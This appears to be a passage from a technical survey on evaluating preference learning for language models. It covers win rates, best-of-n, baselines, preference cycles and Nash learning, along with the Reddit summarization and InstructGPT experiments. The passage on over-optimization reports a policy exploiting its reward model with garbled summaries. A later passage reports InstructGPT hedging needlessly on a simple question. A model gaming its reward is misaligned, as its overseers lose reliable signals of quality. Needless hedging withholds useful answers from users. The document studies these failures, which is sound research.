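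The win rate here depends heavily on how ties are counted. Suppose annotators mark every pair of equal quality as a tie. The policy then has 14.8% wins, 7.1% losses and 78.0% ties. Counting ties as half a win gives 53.9% again, but dropping them gives 67.6%. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) uses a judge that sees each pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped. The researchers discard the pair if the two verdicts disagree, and the win rate is the model's wins divided by all remaining pairs, including ties. Under this rule, the policy would score 14.8% if the judge consistently called equal pairs ties, and 67.6% if its verdicts on them always flipped with the order.

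### The theorem that singles out win rates

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue in *Preference learning made easy* that researchers should understand all of preference learning through win rates. They start with two conditions that an evaluation must meet to respect the comparison data.

The first, preference-consistency, covers the simplest case, with one prompt, a model that always gives the same response and a baseline that always gives the same response. The score must then rise with the chance that an annotator prefers the model's response:

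score = h(P(y beats y₀ | x)), where h is any strictly increasing function

The other condition, prevalence-consistency, requires the score to weight each comparison by how often it comes up. If a model behaves like π₁ a fraction a of the time and like π₂ otherwise, then

score(a π₁ + (1 − a) π₂) = a × score(π₁) + (1 − a) × score(π₂)

The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of baselines. An evaluation that breaks this rule gives weight to responses the model rarely produces, or weights prompts and baselines in proportions the researcher did not choose.

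The proof takes a model apart. Any model with a list of possible responses is a mixture of simpler models, each of which always gives one of them. Prompts and baselines split up in the same way. Preference-consistency fixes the score of every single-response comparison up to the choice of h, and prevalence-consistency fixes the weights for adding them up. The only possible result is

score = E[h(P(y beats y₀ | x))]

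If h leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. The table above is a small example of this calculation, with A and B merged because they are equally good.

The function h can change the result even when both models stay the same. If three annotators judge each pair independently and the majority decides, the win probability p becomes 3p² − 2p³. A good answer then beats a false one 82.2% of the time instead of 73.1%, and the reward-trained policy's score rises from 53.9% to 55.4%.

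Another choice of h is the log-odds, log [p / (1 − p)]. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference between two responses' rewards, so the score becomes the policy's average reward minus the baseline's. This score reflects how much better the policy's responses are, whereas the ordinary win rate measures only how often they are better. The two measures can therefore rank models differently. Suppose each of a steady model's answers has a 60% chance of beating the baseline, while half of an uneven model's answers have a 95% chance and the other half have a 20% chance. The steady model has the higher win rate, 60% against 57.5%, but the uneven model has the higher average log-odds, 0.78 against 0.41, because its best answers are far ahead of the baseline's. Preference data alone can't determine which model a developer should choose.

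The theorem also leaves the researcher to choose the prompts, the baseline, the annotators who supply the preferences, and the instructions those annotators receive. Every such choice produces a valid win rate, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one win rate to another.

Zhang and Ranganath title this part of their paper "Win Rate is the Only Evaluation that can Matter", but their conclusion limits the claim to evaluation "based on preference data alone". If one accepts both conditions, the claim follows only with that limit, because developers often know more than which responses annotators chose. Someone who can check the answers in the A/B/C example can report that false answers fell from 20% to 3.3%, which describes the improvement better than the 53.9% win rate does.

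Prevalence-consistency is also open to objection. A policy that always gives A has the same win rate as one that mixes A and B, so win rates don't reflect the loss of variety that reward learning can cause. Averaging over prompts can also hide serious failures. If a new model wins 52% of comparisons on most prompts but loses every comparison on the 1% that ask about drug doses, its win rate is about 51.5%. A developer could reasonably prefer a measure that gives extra weight to the worst results, even though it violates prevalence-consistency.

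### Whether better training scores mean higher win rates

Zhang and Ranganath then ask which training objectives lead to higher win rates, and define two properties. An objective has win rate-correspondence if improving the objective always improves the win rate. It has win rate-consistency if the policy that does best on the objective also has the highest possible win rate. An objective could have only the second property, in which case fully optimizing it would maximize the win rate, but partial progress might lower it.

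An objective that is a win rate has both properties. RLHF without a KL penalty has such an objective if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the reward model is exact, because the average reward then equals the log-odds version of the win rate plus a constant. With the penalty, the correspondence is weaker, and an improvement in the objective means a higher win rate, a smaller departure from the reference model, or both. The guarantee applies only to the log-odds version. Training that turned the steady model into the uneven one would raise the average reward but lower the ordinary win rate.

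DPO has the same optimum as RLHF with a KL penalty, so it keeps a form of consistency, but it lacks correspondence. One reason is that it usually trains on stored pairs. If all the stored pairs in the A/B/C example compare B with C, and annotators preferred B, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of B's probability to C's, which starts at 1.75 (35 to 20). A policy that never gives A, gives B 70% of the time and gives C 30% of the time raises this ratio to 2.33, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.679. But this policy gives the false answer more often than the starting policy did, and its win rate is 47.7%.

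Fresh samples from the policy don't fully solve the problem. DPO rewards the policy for accurately predicting annotators' choices, which is different from rewarding good answers. Zhang and Ranganath give an example with three answers, one far better than the others. The original model gives the best answer only 10% of the time. One policy leaves that figure at 10% and slightly improves the balance between the two weaker answers. Another raises it to 80% but reverses the order of the weaker two. The second policy has a higher win rate but a worse DPO loss. Zhang and Ranganath suggest that such mismatches explain why developers often get better results when they choose a version of a DPO model by its win rate instead of its loss.

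SFT on preferred answers lacks both properties. In this method, the model generates two responses to each prompt, an annotator picks one, and SFT trains the model on the picks. Let a(y) stand for a response's average preference, the chance that it beats a random response from the original model, b. A model that learns the picks exactly has the distribution

π(y) = 2 × b(y) × a(y)

Since a(y) can't exceed 1, one round of this training can at most double a response's probability. An excellent answer that the model gives 1% of the time can rise to at most 2%.

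The win rate over the original model follows in two steps. It is the average of a(y) over the new policy, which equals 2 × E[a(y)²] over the original one. The average of a(y) over the original model is 0.5, because a model playing itself wins half the time, and so

win rate = 0.5 + 2 × Var[a(y)]

With more than one prompt, the variance is averaged over prompts. If all the model's answers are equally good, the variance is zero and SFT on the preferred answers brings no gain. The more the answers differ in quality, the more it can help.

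In the A/B/C example, the average preference is 54.6% for a good answer and 31.5% for C. The variance of the average preference is 0.0085, and the win rate is 51.7%. C's share falls only from 20% to 12.6%, because annotators sometimes choose C over a good answer and because both answers in some pairs are C. As with the original demonstrations, the SFT loss is lowest when the model copies the picks exactly, so training doesn't reduce C's share any further.

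This limit applies to one round with a weak filter. If developers sample new pairs from the updated model, collect new preferences and train again, C falls to 7.5% after the second round and 4.3% after the third. They can also choose the training answers more strictly. Zhang and Ranganath prove more generally that, for any filter that selects responses for SFT, the gain over 50% equals the covariance between a response's chance of selection and its average preference, divided by the average chance of selection. Removing every false answer brings the win rate to 54.6%, the same as the perfect policy, so the theory doesn't show that SFT must lose to reward learning.

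In theory, RLHF ranks above DPO, and DPO above SFT. Zhang and Ranganath rank them in the opposite order for ease of optimisation, and in their training runs RLHF fell well short of its theoretical win rate.

### Best-of-n as a yardstick

When a model has very many possible answers, each rare, and the judge ranks them without ties or errors, an answer's average preference is its position in the ranking, scaled from 0 to 1. These positions are spread evenly, so their variance is 1/12. The variance formula then gives one round of SFT on preferred answers a win rate of 0.5 + 2/12, or two-thirds.

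Best-of-2 sampling has the same win rate, because keeping the better of two samples produces the same distribution of answers. For larger n there is a simple argument. Draw n + 1 responses from the baseline model, give n of them to the best-of-n policy and leave one for the baseline. Each response is equally likely to be the best of the whole group, so the baseline holds the best one only once in n + 1 times:

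win rate of best-of-n = n / (n + 1)

KL divergence from the baseline = log n − (n − 1) / n

| n | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 3.62 |

A model that beats its own starting point two-thirds of the time has gained no more, by the judge's standard, than the starting model would by generating two answers and letting the judge keep the better one. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) found in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that best-of-n achieves essentially the best possible win rate for a given KL divergence from the base model, so it is a demanding standard for other methods as well as a simple one.

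*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that both formulas are upper bounds. They are nearly accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice in its n samples, but loose when a few answers are common. If a model has only two answers, equally likely and one better than the other, best-of-n can never win more than 75% of comparisons, because the baseline gives the better answer half the time. The KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula for it grows without limit as n increases. In tests with a Gemma model, the KL formula was already loose at n of about 20 for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?"

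The A/B/C example is another such case. If we select by reward, best-of-2 gives C only when both samples are C, which happens 4% of the time. Its win rate under the reward is 58% rather than 66.7%, and its KL divergence is 0.11 rather than 0.19. The annotators in the example, who make mistakes, would prefer its answers only 53.7% of the time.

The formulas also assume that the judge computing the win rate is the one that selected the responses, and the gain may be smaller or absent under a different judge. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. They generated 512 responses to each of 1,319 problems with three models and used a reward model to select among them. The selected response's score kept rising as n grew, but its accuracy peaked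 and then fell. A win rate computed from that reward model's scores would therefore have kept rising while accuracy fell.

### What changes when the baseline changes

A 60% win rate cannot be interpreted without knowing the baseline. Suppose win rates follow the Bradley–Terry model, and model A's score is 0.4 higher than model B's. Against a baseline with the same score as B, A wins 59.9% of comparisons and B wins 50%, a difference of almost ten percentage points. Against a baseline whose score is 4 higher than B's, A wins 2.7% and B wins 1.8%, a difference of less than one percentage point, even though the gap between their scores is unchanged.

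Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured this effect with model judges. They used each of 22 language models in turn as the baseline on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of difficult user requests and creative writing. They compared each resulting ranking with one built from contests between every pair of models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B as the baseline, the two rankings differed in the order of 5 of the 231 pairs of models. With OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the group, as the baseline, they differed on 21 pairs.

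As a baseline, o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those comparisons gave almost no information about how the other models ranked. Very weak baselines caused the same problem by losing so often. The best baseline for ranking a group of models was usually one from the middle of the group, although benchmark designers often choose a very strong or very weak one. When there are only two or three models to compare, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend testing them directly against one another.

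Win rates are even harder to compare between papers. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) reports win rates on the 805-prompt benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, but it changes the protocol and warns that its figures are not comparable with the public leaderboard or other papers. This includes the length-controlled win rates, which adjust for response length, because AlpacaEval computes them relative to whichever reference answers it is given.

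A change of baseline can reverse a ranking even when every annotator is consistent. The steady model beat the original baseline 60% of the time and the uneven model 57.5%. Against a stronger baseline, whose answers have a reward 3 points higher than the original's, the steady model wins 6.9% of comparisons and the uneven model wins 24.9%, because half the uneven model's answers are nearly as good as the new baseline's. This reversal occurs even though the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly for the answers in this example.

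### Cycles

Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If K beats L 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1) and L beats M 70% of the time (2.33 to 1), then K should beat M at 3.5 to 1, or 77.8% of the time. A weaker assumption, strong stochastic transitivity, requires only that K's win rate against M be at least the larger of the other two win rates, here 70%.

Real preferences can violate both assumptions and even be circular. Suppose annotators comparing models K, L and M fall into three groups of equal size. The first values accuracy most and ranks the models K, L, M. The second values brevity and ranks them L, M, K. The third values a friendly tone and ranks them M, K, L. Each annotator is consistent, but two groups prefer K to L, two prefer L to M, and two prefer M to K.

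| | Against K | Against L | Against M |
|---|---|---|---|
| K's win rate | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| L's win rate | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| M's win rate | 67% | 33% | 50% |

A researcher who uses K as the baseline will report that M, at 67%, is much better than L, at 33%. Yet L beats M in two out of three direct comparisons. With L as the baseline, K looks better than M, and with M as the baseline, L looks better than K. Each of these rankings contradicts a direct comparison, even though the annotators made no mistakes and there was enough data.

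Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace this problem to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections and to the Marquis de Condorcet's later voting paradox. Their experiments are mainly on language models, whose choices also form cycles. They also analysed people's answers to moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should spare. A mixture with an effective number of about 2.6 rankings described those answers, which suggests that a single ranking would have hidden real disagreement. These results don't establish how often cycles affect comparisons between whole chat models, where averaging over many prompts may cancel some of them out.

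A reward model can't represent a cycle, because three scores can't each be higher than the next in a circle. Training still produces scores. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that Bradley–Terry training finds the scores whose predicted preferences are closest, in KL divergence, to those in the data. If K, L and M are compared equally often, the closest fit gives all three the same score and so predicts 50% for every pair, although the true figure is 67% or 33%.

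### Ratings from many opponents

One way to avoid relying on a single baseline is to let many models play one another and give each a rating. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives a difference in ratings a fixed meaning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. The perfect policy's 54.6% in the A/B/C example corresponds to a lead of about 32 points. After each contest, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected:

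new R_A = R_A + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that sets the size of each step.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) points out that these updates make ratings depend on the order of the contests, because recent ones count for more. Suppose two models start at 1,000 points, K is 32 and each wins once. The first winner rises to 1,016, then loses 17.5 points and ends at 998.5, while its opponent ends at 1,001.5. The model that won last is ahead, although their records are identical. Favoring recent results may suit a chess player whose strength changes over the years, but a language model with fixed weights doesn't improve between contests. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, therefore fits Bradley–Terry scores to all its votes together. People often still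 call scores on this scale "Elo".

Pooling many opponents makes a rating less sensitive to any one of them, but it still assumes that a single number can describe each model. K, L and M would have equal ratings if each pair played equally often. If most of the contests were between K and L, K would get a higher rating than L only because of the schedule.

### Nash learning

Game theory offers a way to train on preferences that may form cycles. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos, Valko and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two responses together and predicts which one people would choose. It can represent a cycle because it never has to give a response a score of its own. Training then looks for a policy that does as well as possible against its most difficult opponent:

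maximise over π the smallest value, over all opponents π′, of P(π beats π′)

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) writes this as a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If P is a table of win probabilities between responses and each policy is a list of probabilities over responses, the win rate of π against π′ is πᵀPπ′, the average of the table's entries weighted by how often each pair comes up. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing policy alone. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy wins at least 50% of comparisons against any opponent, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the choice of baseline.

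Suppose K, L and M are three possible responses to one prompt, with the same win rates as in the table. A policy that always gave K would win 33% of the time against one that always gave M. A policy that gives each response a third of the time wins 50% against K, L, M and any mixture of them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) connects this solution to maximal lotteries, a voting rule that picks a candidate at random, with probabilities set by the pairwise results. The A/B/C example has no cycle, and the solution is any policy that never gives C.

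The method has drawbacks. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the solution must choose randomly among responses whenever no response is preferred by a majority to each of the others, so two users with the same question may get different kinds of answer. Training is also harder to analyse than ordinary RLHF. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard iterative method can explore too little, and its worst-case losses during learning can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. The paper proposes a version with more exploration that removes this exponential dependence.

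Like the ordinary win rate, Nash learning also counts a narrow preference as much as a strong one if the same share of annotators hold it. And it still averages over people who want different things. In the example with three groups, the equilibrium policy gives each group its least favourite response a third of the time. A developer who knew each user's group could give everyone their first choice.

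## Experiments judged by people: summaries and instruction following, 2020 to 2022

Two experiments at OpenAI established reward learning as a standard step after SFT. In 2020, researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts. In 2022, they used nearly the same method to train InstructGPT to follow instructions. In both experiments, people preferred the outputs of small models trained with reward learning to those of much larger models trained without it.

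### Summaries of Reddit posts

Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used these summaries as example answers for SFT. They started with about 3 million posts and kept 123,169, all with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About two-thirds of the posts they kept were about relationships.

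The SFT models had between 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters, and the researchers used the 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion sizes for reward learning. Annotators made 64,832 comparisons between summaries, some written by Reddit users and the rest by successive versions of the models. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and then ran PPO with a KL penalty.

In the main test, annotators compared each model's summaries with the ones Reddit users had written for the same posts. The 1.3 billion parameter model trained with reward learning won 61% of its comparisons, while the SFT model ten times its size won 43%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this implies that the small model would win about 67% of direct comparisons with the large one.

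One post came from a worker with two jobs who forgot to give one boss the schedule for the other job, so got no shifts that week. The 6.7 billion parameter SFT model incorrectly wrote that the boss had scheduled the worker for the wrong week. The reward-trained model of the same size got this right. The SFT summary scored 3 out of 7 for overall quality, the reward-trained model's scored 5, and the worker's own scored 6. Across the test, 45% of the reward-trained model's summaries got full marks, compared with 20% of the SFT model's and 23% of the Reddit users'.

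The reward-trained models improved most on coverage, which is how much of the post's important information a summary includes. They also wrote longer summaries, and a longer summary can cover more. To separate the two effects, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the comparisons, which amounts to

log-odds that A beats B = q(A) − q(B) + c × log(length of A / length of B)

Here q is a fitted quality score for each model and c is the effect of length. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term. This adjustment lowered the 6.7 billion parameter model's win rate against human summaries by about five points, to about 65%. Length explained about a third of the gap between this model and the SFT model of the same size.

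The adjustment assumes that extra length helps every model equally. It may also overcorrect, since some of the extra words gave readers information they needed. However, the reward model favoured length more than people did. When annotators improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version about 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher less than two-thirds of the time. Researchers later found a similar bias in models used as judges.

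The reward-trained models also did better on a task they had not been trained for. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the 6.7 billion parameter reward-trained model averaged 5.25 out of 7, while the SFT model trained on the same Reddit posts averaged 4.41. An SFT model trained on the news summaries averaged 5.40, and its summaries were 70% longer.

The news test also showed that beating a human-written summary can mean little. Annotators rated the human-written news summaries 5.54 on average and the first three sentences of each article 6.23. The researchers checked the 20 cases where annotators had preferred the opening sentences by three points or more. In 13 of them the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article. The human summaries were "highlights" from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the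 headline. The Reddit summaries were also written for a different audience, other Reddit users rather than OpenAI's annotators.

### Too much training on the reward

Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies, each with a different KL penalty, against an earlier version of their reward model to find out how far they could safely optimize against it. Annotators then compared the policies' summaries with the human-written ones.

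Light training against the reward model improved the summaries. With further training, the reward model predicted more improvement, but annotators liked the summaries less. Eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. This failure is known as over-optimization, and later experiments studied it in more detail, using a model in place of the annotators.

The most extreme published samples come from a policy with a KL divergence of about 250 from the SFT model. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, its summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Another summary used "stubbornly postponees" for a landlord who hadn't repaired a fridge, and several end with "pls halp". The summaries still give a rough idea of each post, but the policy had converged on one strange style that the reward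 model scored highly.

The main models stopped at a KL divergence of 14 to 18. By the best-of-n formula, a divergence of 18 corresponds to choosing the best of nearly 180 million samples, but this overstates how strongly PPO had optimized the reward. At the same average reward, annotators found PPO and best-of-n summaries about equally good, although PPO had moved further from the SFT model. PPO therefore also changes the policy in ways that don't increase the reward, so KL divergence alone is a poor guide to when over-optimization will begin.

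Rewards that are not learned can also fail this way. When the researchers ran best-of-n with ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner than with the reward model and at a much lower level.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the recipe from summarization, a single task with a fairly clear goal, to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for, such as stories, lists of ideas, rewritten text and answers to questions. They started from GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters and hired about 40 contractors as annotators. The annotators wrote example answers for SFT and ranked four to nine responses to each prompt for the reward model, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt.

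The main win rates use the 175 billion parameter SFT model as the baseline, because its performance was near the middle of the group. Later tests of baselines with model judges confirmed that a baseline near the middle is a sensible choice for ranking several models. The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not in the training data.

| Model (175 billion parameters) | Win rate against the SFT model |
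|---|---|
| InstructGPT (SFT and reward learning) | 73.4% |
| GPT-3 with SFT on FLAN | 29.8% |
| GPT-3 with SFT on T0 | 26.8% |

FLAN and T0 are public collections of language tasks, such as classification and translation, with instructions added. The models fine-tuned on them each saw roughly a million examples. The SFT baseline saw about 13,000, but it beat the FLAN model about 70% of the time and the T0 model about 73%. Better-suited demonstrations therefore made about as much difference to the win rate as reward learning did. Ouyang and colleagues note that classification and question answering make up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming make up about 57%.

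In direct comparisons, InstructGPT also beat the FLAN and T0 models 78% and 79% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model would predict about 87% and 88% from the figures in the table. A win rate averaged over many kinds of prompt need not follow the formula, even if annotators' choices on each prompt do. The estimate of 67% for the Reddit models may be off for the same reason.

In the best-known result, annotators preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They preferred even the 1.3 billion parameter InstructGPT to the 175 billion parameter GPT-3. When GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with examples, the 175 billion parameter InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reward learning, because InstructGPT had also had SFT on demonstrations and GPT-3 had not.

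The 73.4% comes closer, but the two models differed in other ways. One was the source of their training prompts.

| Training stage | Prompts by annotators | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

Customers wrote the test prompts, and InstructGPT was trained on far more prompts like these than the SFT model was. SFT on 30,000 customer prompts might have closed some of the gap. The demonstrations were also short, averaging 38 tokens for the annotators' prompts and 88 for the customers'. If the SFT model learned to give short answers, some of its losses to InstructGPT may be due to length. Ouyang and colleagues do not report a win rate adjusted for length.

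The baseline also differed from the model from which reinforcement learning started. That model was trained on two passes through the demonstrations, with some pretraining text mixed in, while the baseline had 16 passes. The researchers had tuned the baseline to do well by itself, which makes the comparison fairer to SFT but means that the 73.4% doesn't measure the effect of a single change to one model.

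For scale, a perfect judge who kept the best of three answers from the SFT model would achieve a 75% win rate in the ideal case. InstructGPT's improvement was probably larger than this comparison suggests, because its annotators agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and disagreement pulls win rates towards 50%. The training also took little computing compared with pretraining. It used about 60 petaflop/s-days, twelve times as much as SFT but less than 2% of what OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3.

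### Benchmark losses that the win rate missed

Reward learning made the model worse on several standard language tests. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt. The last column shows the remedy.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | Reward learning | Reward learning with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
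| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax". A stronger KL penalty did not fix them. In tests on the smallest model, even 100 times the usual strength didn't restore the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, and it greatly reduced the reward. What worked better was to mix ordinary pretraining into reinforcement learning:

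objective = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ × E[log π(pretraining text)]

The new term is the cross-entropy objective from pretraining, weighted by γ. A token-level loss was therefore the best remedy for the side effects of a response-level reward. Adding it recovered most of the lost performance, and "InstructGPT" usually refers to the models trained with it.

Adding the pretraining term did not change annotators' preferences much, although it raised the SQuADv2 score by 18 points. Customers rarely asked for the skills that benchmarks like SQuADv2 test, so a win rate on customers' prompts gave little sign that the model trained without the term had lost them.

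### Lower loss and preferred answers

Stiennon and colleagues give three reasons why training a model to predict human text may not produce the answers people want:

- The loss doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as made-up facts, from harmless ones, such as choosing a different synonym.
- The model learns to give some probability to every demonstration, including the bad ones.
- Exposure bias can make the output worse, because the model must continue its own text.

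The experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed to the gap. Exposure bias seems the least likely to have mattered much, because the summaries were short. The researchers also had every model choose its most likely token at each step, so the SFT models seldom produced the unusual wording they had learned from odd demonstrations. Their summaries still lost to the reward-trained model's.

The researchers directly tested whether a lower loss goes with a better summary. They took pairs of summaries that one model had written for the same post and measured how often the annotator preferred the one with the higher log probability, and therefore the lower loss, under an SFT model. Random guessing would match the annotator's choice 50% of the time.

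| Predictor of the annotator's choice | Pairs from the 1.3B SFT model | Pairs from the 6.7B SFT model | Pairs from the 6.7B reward-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability (6.7B SFT model) | 61.9% | 54.3% | 47.3% |
| Reward model (6.7B) | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Another annotator | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Greater length | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% |

Log probability predicted quality modestly well among the weakest model's summaries, but no better than chance among the best model's. Using a larger SFT model to compute it didn't reliably improve its predictions. The reward model predicted annotators' choices about as well as another annotator could, even on the hardest pairs.

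Length accounts for part of this failure. Each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1, so log probability tends to favour short summaries. Among the reward-trained model's pairs, the longer summary had the higher log probability about 30% of the time, while annotators picked the longer one 56% of the time. Averaging the loss over tokens might have worked somewhat better.

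Ouyang and colleagues found the same separation during SFT. Their models' loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one epoch, a single pass through the training data. They trained for 16 epochs instead of stopping there, as is usual, because further training raised both the reward model's scores and the annotators' ratings. They chose the final SFT models by reward score because it predicted human preferences better than the loss did.

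For example, suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, each of which appears in half the held-out demonstrations. A model that gives each answer 50% of the time has an average loss of 0.69. If more training leads it to give one answer 95% of the time and the other 5%, the average loss rises to 1.52, although every answer it gives is still good. Held-out loss penalizes the model for being too sure which good answer a person would write, but this doesn't make the answer a user reads any worse. The InstructGPT experiment didn't test this explanation, but its result is a reason not to choose SFT models by loss alone. Doing so would have given the researchers a weaker baseline and made reward learning look better.

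### Whose preferences the annotators expressed

In an earlier OpenAI project, annotators had liked summaries that the researchers thought were poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their annotators closely. New recruits judged a shared set of summaries and, for some of them, learned right away which one the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the recruits who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They answered questions in a shared chat room and later dismissed the weakest performers. Annotators also had to write down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities.

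The training worked, as annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time on one set of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. But the same training shaped both the reward and the test. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one they judged to be good, and hired annotators because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. The 61% win rate shows that reward learning can teach a model a particular group's criteria, which Reddit users hadn't seen when they wrote the summaries used as both SFT data and baseline.

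Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the annotators who had supplied the training data. They hired a second group from the same companies without giving it the screening test that the first group had passed. The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. They also divided the original annotators into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of annotators whose data they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the remaining group with 69.6%.

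The reward had therefore captured more than the habits of a few individuals. But the second group had the same employer and did the same kind of paid work, so its agreement is weaker evidence of what the general public would prefer. The annotators also had not written the prompts themselves, and they often had to guess what a customer wanted.

Some of the researchers' criteria had side effects. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately, and listed the cannonball's size, weight and density among the unknowns. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged like this partly because they had told annotators to reward answers that acknowledge the limits of one's knowledge, and the reward model learned this preference, which the policy then took too far.

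### Equal budgets and better demonstrations

In the Reddit experiment, reward learning used thousands of hours of work by trained annotators, while SFT used only summaries that users had posted. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would have required annotators to spend a similar amount of time writing good demonstrations, but they considered this too expensive. Without that comparison, their result could be due to better data as much as to a better objective.

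In a later OpenAI project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarize sections of a book and then to summarize the summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. They tested the two methods against each other on short sections of books. The same trained annotators wrote demonstrations and compared model outputs, so both methods had data of similar quality.

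After the first 5,000 to 10,000 demonstrations, reward learning on comparisons worked about as well as SFT on more demonstrations. Beyond 10,000 to 20,000 demonstrations, an additional comparison helped far more than an additional demonstration. Comparisons were also three times as fast to collect. Wu and colleagues' results are better evidence for reward learning than the 61% win rate, but they support a narrower claim, that reward learning did better once the model had learned most of what demonstrations could easily teach it. InstructGPT used about 13,000 demonstrations, which is in the range where this change happened, although its tasks were much more varied.

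Researchers can also put human feedback into the demonstrations. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, had InstructGPT summarize 100 Reddit posts and then wrote comments on what each summary got wrong or left out. InstructGPT used each comment to write 20 revisions of the summary, and a program kept the revision closest in meaning to the comment. The researchers then used ordinary SFT to train the 175 billion parameter GPT-3 on the 100 revised summaries.

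| Model | Win rate against human summaries |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 with SFT on revised summaries | 51% |
| GPT-3 with SFT on InstructGPT's first attempts | 44% |
| InstructGPT | 35% |
| GPT-3 | 19% |

After SFT on 100 examples, GPT-3's summaries won about half of their comparisons with the Reddit users' own. Stiennon and colleagues' largest SFT model had won 43% after training on more than 100,000 of the users' summaries. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because GPT-3 was 13 times larger and different people judged the summaries. Scheurer and colleagues tested on 100 posts, with one of the researchers as the only judge, and the standard error on most of the win rates is about five percentage points. The model trained on revised summaries beat the one trained on first attempts in 57% of direct comparisons, which could be chance.

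This method also relied on reward learning. InstructGPT wrote the revisions, and its skill at following the researchers' comments came partly from training on human preferences.

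## Experiments judged by models: why the route through a reward can win

OpenAI's experiments left open how much of reward learning's advantage came from its objective and how much from its data. Answering that takes many training runs that differ in only one respect, and each run needs fresh judgments. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers about $300 for 1,000 comparisons, while language models supplied the same number for $12. Researchers can also treat one model's scores as the "true" preferences, train a policy on an imperfect copy, and score the policy with the original. The results then describe that judge's preferences, which may differ from people's.

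### Simulated annotators

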